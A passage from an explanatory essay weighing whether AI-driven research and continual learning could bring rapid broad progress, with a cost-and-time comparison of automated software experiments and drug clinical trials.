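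The most important reply to Reed and Patel is that AI systems might discover better ways to learn. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to improve its benchmark scores could find a way to learn from very few examples and keep learning during use. Such a method would reduce C in the shared-cost formula in every field, so narrow progress could quickly become broad.

Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. But designers can build things with abilities they lack themselves, as engineers did when they built aircraft that fly. AI systems have also solved long-standing problems in mathematics without human-like learning, although a proof is much easier to check than a general learning method.

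Reed replies, more convincingly, that AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which learning method was best without trying the methods on a varied set of real problems. However, these don't have to be the problems the system will face later. Evolution shaped human learning long before anyone performed surgery or wrote software. A company could test learning methods on unfamiliar games, simulations and old records it had kept out of training. A method might still do well on these tests and fail elsewhere, just as models that were good at ARC-AGI-2 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3.

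Experts disagree about how soon continual learning will arrive. In December 2025, Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also considers it a major bottleneck, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that AI could transform the economy even without continual learning, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do.

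If continual learning arrives, AI systems will have an advantage over people because copies can share what they learn, whereas a company has to train every new employee. In June 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that the result could be a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies do different jobs across the economy and learn from all of them. He expects the gains to shrink as the number of copies grows, since the millionth AI consultant would probably see little that the others had missed.

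This kind of explosion couldn't happen in secret inside a data centre. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. If models learned mainly from use, the company would have lost four months of learning from its customers.

### A software test and a clinical trial

Some researchers expect AI to speed up research in nearly every field. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, possibly including medical advances that greatly extend healthy life. But many medical advances need clinical trials, which are very different from the tests AI agents run on software.

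*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the improvements found in Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Each test took about five minutes on one chip, which would cost 13 to 25 cents at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At that speed, one chip could run about 105,000 tests in a year. By contrast, a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before a drug's approval, usually takes one to four years, according to the US Food and Drug Administration.

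The costs differ even more. Karpathy's agent found about 20 improvements for less than $10 each in chip time. Thorstad's figures imply that by the 2000s, drug companies spent more than a billion dollars on research for each approved drug. Both amounts include the cost of failures. They don't compare value for money, since a new drug is worth far more than a slightly faster training run. But about 680 of the agent's 700 attempts failed, and nobody could afford to develop drugs by running hundreds of unsuccessful phase 3 trials for every 20 that succeeded.

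At the largest scale, a single AI training run can cost more than $100 million and take three months or more. But AI researchers can usually learn something from a much smaller model first, while medicine has no equally good substitute for treating patients and waiting.

Suppose a drug takes four years of laboratory work and six years of trials. If AI made the laboratory work instantaneous, development would still take six years, only about 1.7 times as fast as before. Better predictions could also mean fewer drugs fail, and companies could test many more drugs at once if they had enough money and patients. Medicine might then produce far more new drugs each year, but the first of them would still take six years to reach patients unless the trials became shorter.
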